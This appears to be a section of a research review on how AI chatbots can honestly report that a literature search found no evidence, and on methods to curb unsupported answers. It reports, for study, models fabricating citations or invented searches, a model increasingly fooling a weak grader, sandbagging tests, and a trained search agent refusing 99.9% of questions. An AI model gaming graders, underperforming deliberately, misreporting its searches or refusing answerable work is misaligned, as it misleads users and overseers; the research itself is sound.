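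Kew and Welsh, in *A new approach to 'empty' reviews*, accept the complaint about cost and propose a shorter format for important questions, which would keep the thorough search but reduce the work that follows it. This complaint hardly applies to a chatbot, because it has already done the search when it finds nothing, and a null report takes only a few more lines. The complaint that an empty result doesn't help anyone decide what to do is harder to answer, and it is the main reason to let a model add something after the null report.

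### Making an empty search checkable

A reader can check a cited trial by opening it, but can only check an empty result by examining the search. Reviewers often describe their searches too poorly for that. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues therefore developed a 16-item checklist, starting from 405 candidate items in 61 sources and narrowing them down through expert surveys, a conference and public comment. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA-S*, ask authors to give, among other things:

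- the name of each database and the platform they used to search it
- any registries of planned and ongoing studies they searched
- the search terms for each source, copied and pasted exactly as run
- any limits on date, language or study design
- the date of the last search
- the number of records each source returned

The exact search terms matter because small changes in wording can change what a search finds, as happened when Elicit searched for glaucoma studies. If a model writes only "I searched for research on humidity and literacy", the administrator can't tell whether the search would have found a trial of "humidification" and "orthography".

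The date matters because empty results can become outdated. In *Empty reviews in Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, Jamtvedt, Johansen and colleagues identified 31 reviews that had been empty in an earlier version, only ten of which were still empty in early 2007. They couldn't trace most reviews' histories because of poor record-keeping, so the 31 may not be typical. Yaffe and colleagues found that about half of the empty reviews in 2010 had gone more than two years without an update.

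The checklist covers how to report a search, not how to conduct one, so a reviewer could follow it perfectly and still have searched badly. Cumpston and colleagues partly address this by asking reviewers to consider how their search could have missed studies, instead of emphasizing how comprehensive it was. Chatbots should also consider what their searches could have missed.

Even experts find it difficult to report a search in full. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews co-authored by a librarian had reproducible searches. Full reporting should be easier for a chatbot, because the software around the model can record every query and copy it into the reply. The model shouldn't write this part from memory, because Search-R1 described findings that no search had returned, and a model could also describe a search it never ran.

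### The harm of a false null

Wrongly reporting that no evidence exists can do as much damage as fabricating a citation. A doctor who reads that no trial exists may stop looking and miss a treatment that works, or continue with one that a trial found harmful. A researcher may spend a grant repeating finished work. This mistake is also harder to catch than an invented trial, because it gives the reader no citation to check and discourages the search that would expose it.

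A model that finds no evidence should write "I found none" rather than "None exists", which a single overlooked trial would make false. "I found none" describes only one search, so it stays true if a trial turns up later, and it lets the reader know that another search could be worthwhile. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) suggests similar wording for human reviewers: "We found no studies to help us answer our question."

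A model can truthfully use the cautious wording "I found none" after a single careless query, so how much the sentence tells the reader depends on the description of the search that comes with it. Zyskind's experiments showed that models are particularly prone to false nulls when the paper that answers the question is missing from their results, so a model that searched only briefly should say so plainly.

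The model can sometimes justify a stronger statement. If the user supplies a fixed set of documents and the model reads them all, as in the bicameralism experiment, it can say that they contain no such evidence. If several thorough searches of the right databases find nothing, the model can add that a published trial is unlikely, which is more helpful than repeating that one might exist.

### The parts of a null report

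Pitcher and colleagues advise reviewers who could not answer their question to say so, and why, in their first key message, because some people read only that message. A model that cannot find the requested evidence should likewise report this first. In the same sentence, it should restate the question and the kind of evidence the user required, so that the user can spot a misunderstanding. For example, if the model misread the request as being about dehumidifiers, the user would see the mistake in the first sentence.

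The report should next list the places searched, the exact terms, the date, the number of records, and anything that might have caused the search to miss a study. It should then name the nearest study and explain how it differs from what the user asked for.

Naming the nearest study carries some risk. In Zyskind's experiments, closely related papers led models to describe open questions as partly answered. The Cochrane handbook's rule for excluded studies suggests a way to limit this risk. The model can name the study and explain why it doesn't qualify, but leave out its results. The administrator can then see how far the search got without taking the ventilation trial as evidence for humidifiers. If no study comes close, the model should say so instead of citing a distant one.

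The following reply is an illustration, with an imaginary search and an imaginary ventilation trial.

> I found no randomized trial that tested whether classroom humidifiers improve pupils' spelling scores. On December 3, 2026, I searched ERIC, PubMed and the Cochrane Central Register of Controlled Trials, with no limits on date or language, using these terms: (humidifier* OR humidification OR "indoor humidity") AND (spelling OR literacy OR "school performance") AND (pupil* OR student* OR classroom*). The searches returned 112 records: 61 from ERIC, 43 from PubMed and 8 from Cochrane. I read every title and abstract and four full articles, and none qualified. The closest study randomly assigned 30 classrooms to improved or ordinary ventilation and measured arithmetic, but it didn't test humidifiers or measure spelling. I didn't search dissertations or registries of ongoing trials, and I could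 have missed a trial whose abstract mentions only "air quality". You can't conclude from this search whether humidifiers work. If you'd like, I can look for non-randomized studies or explain why humidity might matter.

A real report would also cite and link to the ventilation trial. A chatbot could shorten the reply for most readers by putting the search terms and counts behind a link, as long as the first sentence, the date and the main gaps in the search stay visible.

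### What may follow the null report

The last sentence of that example reflects one position in a dispute over what should follow the report of the search. Some people think the answer should end with that report, because the user excluded argument. Others would let the model add clearly labeled reasoning, since anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. The model could also ask the user what to do next. The best option depends partly on who is asking.

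A doctor treating a child with liver disease may need to prevent swollen veins from bleeding. Jones lists four empty reviews from 2019 to 2021 on ways to prevent a first bleed in such children, including beta-blockers and tying off the veins with bands. If the doctor asks for only randomized trials in children, a null report is accurate, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Labeled reasoning might help, and a specialist is well placed to judge it. But a specialist probably knows the physiology already, and Howick describes drugs for irregular heartbeats where such reasoning failed badly. Cochrane leaves the step from evidence to treatment recommendations to the people who write clinical guidelines, because it requires other information and judgment. The doctor would probably gain more from an offer to look for trials in adults or observational studies of children.

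A researcher checking whether an idea is new has much less use for argument. Reasoning about how humidity might affect spelling doesn't show whether anyone has run the trial. The answer can end after explaining how the search was done and how the nearest study differs from the researcher's idea. Further discussion could undermine a clear opening verdict, as it did in Zyskind's experiments. The most useful question to ask this user is whether the search should include other terms.

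The case for labeled reasoning is strongest with a casual user, who might type "only real studies please" and mean little more than "don't make things up". This user may be happy with a short explanation, but is also the most likely to forget the label or to copy the explanation into a message without it. The votes for irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* suggest that many people may not carefully separate evidence from the text around it.

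An offer at the end of a complete null report suits all three reasonably well. The doctor and the casual user can accept it, and the researcher can ignore it, since it adds only one sentence. It is also better than asking a question before the search, which would delay the answer when "only randomized trials" is already clear. If the reply goes to a computer program instead of a person, nobody can accept the offer, so the model should stop after the report.

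Serious danger should be an exception. If the doctor's question named a drug that is unsafe for children, the model should say so even without a randomized trial, because a doctor who limits the evidence for a drug's benefit is hardly asking the model to withhold a warning.

The main experiments on substitution did not compare how real users respond to these endings, so this preference rests on argument. A trial could test it fairly easily by giving people different endings and later asking them what the research had found. If people who read labeled reasoning remembered that it was reasoning, the case for leaving it out would be much weaker.

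### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework that covers, among other things, how models should follow instructions and resolve conflicts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. This comparison uses the constitution of January 21, 2026, and the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has continued to revise.

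The Model Spec and the constitution give similar guidance on following instructions. The Model Spec lets a user's instruction override the model's default style, so "only randomized trials" should outweigh a general preference for fuller answers. It also asks the model to consider the intention behind the words. The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". The answer to the administrator should therefore probably say more than "none" without becoming an essay on dry air.

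Both documents also condemn unlabeled substitution. The Model Spec counts it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. A reply that argues for humidifiers without mentioning that the search found no trials fits this description if the model knows what it is leaving out. The constitution comes closer to endorsing a null report directly. It says that Claude should not deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise, and that Claude may simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified. Neither rule clearly forbids labeled reasoning, so they don't settle the dispute over what may follow a null report.

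The constitution asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. When a user restricts which evidence may be used, this ranking works only if a "right" answer must also respect that restriction. Reporting that the evidence is missing then counts as a right answer. Otherwise it would count as no answer, and a correct answer from memory would rank above it.

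These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after the constitution, seldom abstained, even when the system prompt told it to answer "unknown" if the search found no supporting evidence.

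## Methods that stop or correct unsupported answers

Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence often has little effect, so researchers have looked for methods that check an answer before the user sees it, train the model to abstain, or get the model to report its own violations.

### What declining to answer costs

With selective answering, a system declines the questions it is likely to get wrong. Two measures describe the result:

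coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, then starts declining the ones it is least confident about.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| 80 | 56 | 24 | 80% | 30% |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 50% | 16% |

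Declining the first 20 questions prevents 16 wrong answers and loses four right ones. Declining another 30 prevents 16 more wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. Whether declining those 30 is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Abstaining lowers the risk, meaning the share of given answers that are wrong, only if the model's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right declined half of them at random, it would on average lose 30 right answers and still be wrong on 40% of the questions it answered. The risk can also rise, as it did from 55% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 when Chandradevan and colleagues added their instruction to answer "unknown".

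If the scoring counts true answers from memory as correct, a method can achieve low selective risk without enforcing the user's restriction.

### Checking a claim one condition at a time

A program could split the administrator's request into three conditions: the study assigned classrooms at random, tested humidifiers, and measured spelling. The ventilation trial meets only the first condition.

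*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites a claim as short conditions and marks the critical ones. A separate, smaller model then estimates the probability that each sentence of the evidence implies each condition, and the probability that it contradicts it. For each condition, the system keeps the highest probability of each kind. The condition counts as contradicted if the highest contradiction probability passes a fixed threshold, as supported if only the highest implication probability does, and as lacking evidence if neither does.

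The rule for combining the conditions depends on the dataset. For SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. For PubMedQA, a dataset of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, the system can answer yes if the abstract supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none. The ventilation trial would fail the SciFact rule but could pass the PubMedQA rule.

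The system abstains when its confidence is too low. Confidence is the largest value of |e − c| among the critical conditions, so a single well-supported condition produces high confidence even if the evidence doesn't mention the others. This is a serious weakness because related studies typically match only part of a request.

Six language models took turns writing the conditions, from the small Flan-T5-large to GPT-5.2. The table gives the range of their error rates.

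| Dataset | Risk when answering everything | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 59.5% to 60.5% | 49.6% to 50.6% |
| PubMedQA | 44.0% to 65.0% | 46.3% to 66.3% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstaining often halved the risk. But on PubMedQA, declining a fifth of the questions slightly raised the risk for all six models, so any large improvement must have required declining many more.

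When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system labeled every SciFact claim "not enough information" and scored 100%, so that must have been the correct label for every claim in the test. The complete system was right about 40% of the time, which means it labeled about 60% of the claims as supported or contradicted on inadequate evidence. This is close to the error that an evidence-restricted request should prevent.

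Splitting the claim didn't help either. On PubMedQA, accuracy was 55% with both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large when the system treated each question as a single condition, but 35.0% and 37.5%, respectively, when it split the question. Abdaljalil and colleagues defend splitting because it identifies which part of a claim lacks support. That helps with a null report, which should explain why the nearest study doesn't qualify, but only if the checks are accurate.

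The method doesn't need the language model's weights (its parameters), so anyone could add it to a commercial chatbot.

### Changing the names in the evidence

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding answers that come from memory when the supplied documents don't settle the question. The method replaces the names of people, organizations and places with invented ones, and shifts dates by up to ten years. It makes the same changes in the question and the documents, so the relationships between them stay the same. If the documents determine the answer, the new answer should match the old one once the original names are restored.

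One question asks what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says only that he spent much of his career as a winger, and the model answers "winger". When Bale becomes "Elian Voss", the model gives the same answer, but with two other invented names it reports that it has no information. The score is the share of altered versions that agree with the original,

s = 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

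The method abstains here because it keeps the original answer only if s is at least 0.60, which means two of the three versions must agree.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and MIRAGE pair factual questions with documents, FEVER requires the model to judge whether retrieved passages support a claim, and FaithEval contains only questions that can't be answered from its documents.

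| Model | FaithEval abstention, ordinary prompt | FaithEval abstention, Twin Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.7% | 64.1% |
| Mistral Small | 28.8% | 65.6% |

On FEVER, Twin Worlds raised accuracy for all three models, for example from 62.6% to 65.5% for GPT-5.1.

Nguyen and colleagues also selected 200 unanswerable questions on which two rival methods favored answering. One rival checks whether repeated answers agree, and the other estimates whether the documents contain enough information. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these questions and the rivals on 9% and 11%, but the selection guaranteed that the rivals would do badly. Four other methods that played no part in the selection give a fairer comparison. They abstained on 18% to 31% of the questions.

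The method may lose many more useful answers than the main results suggest. It abstained on only 0.3% to 2.9% of the HotpotQA and MIRAGE questions. But in a check on 200 questions from the same two datasets, it agreed with human judges on 86% of those they considered answerable, which implies that it declined about 14%.

Invented names work better than other real names at preventing unsupported answers. When passages mentioned the right people or places but did not support the answer, GPT-5.1 repeated its original answer 21.5% of the time with invented names and 47.5% of the time with other real names. The model probably draws on facts it remembers about the real names.

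Twin Worlds relies on replacing names, so it suits questions about particular people, places and organizations. The humidifier question contains no names, so the altered versions would be almost identical to the original and the model would probably repeat its earlier answer. The method also runs the model four times for each question, which takes about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), but it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

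### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Changing the training reward could make a model abstain without an outside checker. According to *BAPO* (2026), search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know, even when the evidence is insufficient.

Right-or-wrong scoring gives an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer, so a common training method, which compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same question, can't favor the abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and also tested other rewards for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

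| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1, which is a good trade for most purposes. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced right answers by another 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. Averaged over CRAG and three datasets that the model had not trained on, the neutral reward produced 7.8 points fewer right answers than right-or-wrong training, and reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%.

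Search agents are harder to train this way, because abstaining takes much less work than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that had no prior practice in searching. When a right answer earned a reward of 1 and abstaining earned 0.05, the agent learned to decline 99.9% of questions. The effects of adding unanswerable questions to the training set varied widely. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent without search practice declined 52.2% of the test questions, while one with practice declined 1.8%.

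Zhang and colleagues therefore set a different abstention reward for each question. They estimated the probability p that an ordinary agent would answer it correctly, and started from a reward of

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. (A further correction adjusts the reward when the agent abstains more or less often than expected.) A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering earns p on average. With γ = 1, abstaining pays better whenever p is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, it does so only when p is below about 25%, so the agent has more reason to try.

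With γ = 0.2, an agent with practice in searching declined 19.2% of the questions. Compared with the same agent trained without a reward for abstaining, it had a lower selective risk (33.8% vs. 44.1%) and a slightly lower share of right answers (52.9% vs. 55.2%). The researchers warn that such an agent may decline more often on subjects that models know poorly, such as minority cultures. The same could happen with neglected research topics, and some of the extra refusals would be false nulls.

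A doctor and a casual user may want different levels of caution, so ideally users could set the level in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They stated a confidence threshold in each training question and penalized errors using the threshold-based penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model did not adjust to the threshold and declined to answer too often even when the threshold was zero.

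He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a step that rescales the rewards. For each sampled answer, the training algorithm computes

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If three of four sampled answers are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% target and 9 points at a 90% target. The formula gives the wrong answer −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same cancellation happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards, as most informative groups do.

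He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating training. With these changes, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% across eight test sets. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

The method worked much better for mathematics than for remembered facts. On SimpleQA, a larger model missed its accuracy targets by 37 points on average. This implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question, so abstaining more often barely improved its accuracy. Recalling an obscure reference is more like SimpleQA than like mathematics, so a user who demands 90% confidence shouldn't expect 90% of the references to be real.

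All these methods change the model's weights, so only a developer or someone with an open model can use them. They should reduce fabricated citations and false claims, but their rewards depend mainly on whether the answer is correct. A developer who wants the model to follow a restriction such as "only randomized trials" would have to include it in the reward.

### Training a model to confess

Confession training teaches a model to report what was wrong with its answer but leaves the answer unchanged. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty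 and completeness, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without matching those lengths, then admitted this in its confession. For the humidifier request, an honest confession would list "cite only randomized trials" and report that the answer cited none. An application could request the confession before displaying the answer, and ask for a null report if the model admits a violation.

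In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might confess even if it cheats on the main task. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. But once the model has cheated, describing the trick is an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing denial. OpenAI tested this with a weak grader. The model increasingly fooled the grader in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

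Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instruction was ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This makes confessions less useful for catching answers that rely on related studies. A model should be able to admit that it found no trial if it knows this, but not if it wrongly believes the ventilation trial qualifies.

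In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to avoid a high score. The researchers also gave confessions to an automated monitor, which in many cases did worse with them than with the model's written reasoning.

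Models may also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to inventing citations on eight of 40 questions, while two Qwen models each did so on one. The researchers had not trained any of these models to invent citations, but ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of the confessions may have been true. An application that withheld every answer that came with a confession would withhold some good answers because of false confessions.

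Confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting in a small add-on that is off while the model writes its main answer. Both methods require access to the weights.

### Looking up the references

A reference checker does not need this access. It looks up each citation in databases such as Crossref, as Zhao, Tang and Qian's program did. It can flag a fabricated trial before the user wastes time looking for it.

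False alarms are the main drawback of citation checkers, especially for chatbots with web search, which rarely invent references. If the most sensitive tool that Badalova and Mayr tested had checked the citations from Liu, Jin and colleagues' test on Cochrane questions, at the same error rates it would have flagged about 22 fakes and 3,900 real works. More than 99% of its warnings would have been wrong, and deleting every flagged reference would have removed about half the real works. Checkers are more useful for models that answer from memory, which often fabricate references. Even then, a warning should prompt a second look instead of automatic deletion.

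Even a perfect check that sources exist would pass the ventilation trial, or a real article cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Some databases label study types, so a program could reject reviews when the user wants randomized trials, but the ventilation trial would pass that test too.

Checking references can also change the type of substitution. If software rejects a fake reference and prompts the model for another, the model may supply a real study that doesn't answer the question. The software should therefore accept fewer references than requested, or none.

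### Comparing the remedies

The table includes three remedies from the earlier experiments: giving the model an explicit option to reply "no evidence", having the search tool report when a search fails, and building the answer from the model's separate judgments of each paper.

| Remedy | Substitution it mainly addresses | Useful answers lost | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit "no evidence" option | Items invented to fill a quota | Not measured where evidence existed | No |
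| Search tool that reports failure | Answers from memory or irrelevant passages | Depends on false alarms | No |
| Answer built from separate judgments | Related studies presented as near matches | Few, unless the judgments are wrong | No |
| Condition-by-condition checks | Related studies and unsupported claims | One in five declined at 80% coverage, with mixed results | No |
| Twin Worlds | Claims from memory about named people, places or organizations | 0.3% to 2.9% in the main tests, perhaps 14% | No |
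| Abstention training | Fabricated references and false claims | About 2 to 8 points of right answers | Yes |
| Confession training | Any violation the model recognizes | None, unless software withholds answers | Yes |
| Reference checking | Fabricated citations | Real references flagged by mistake | No |
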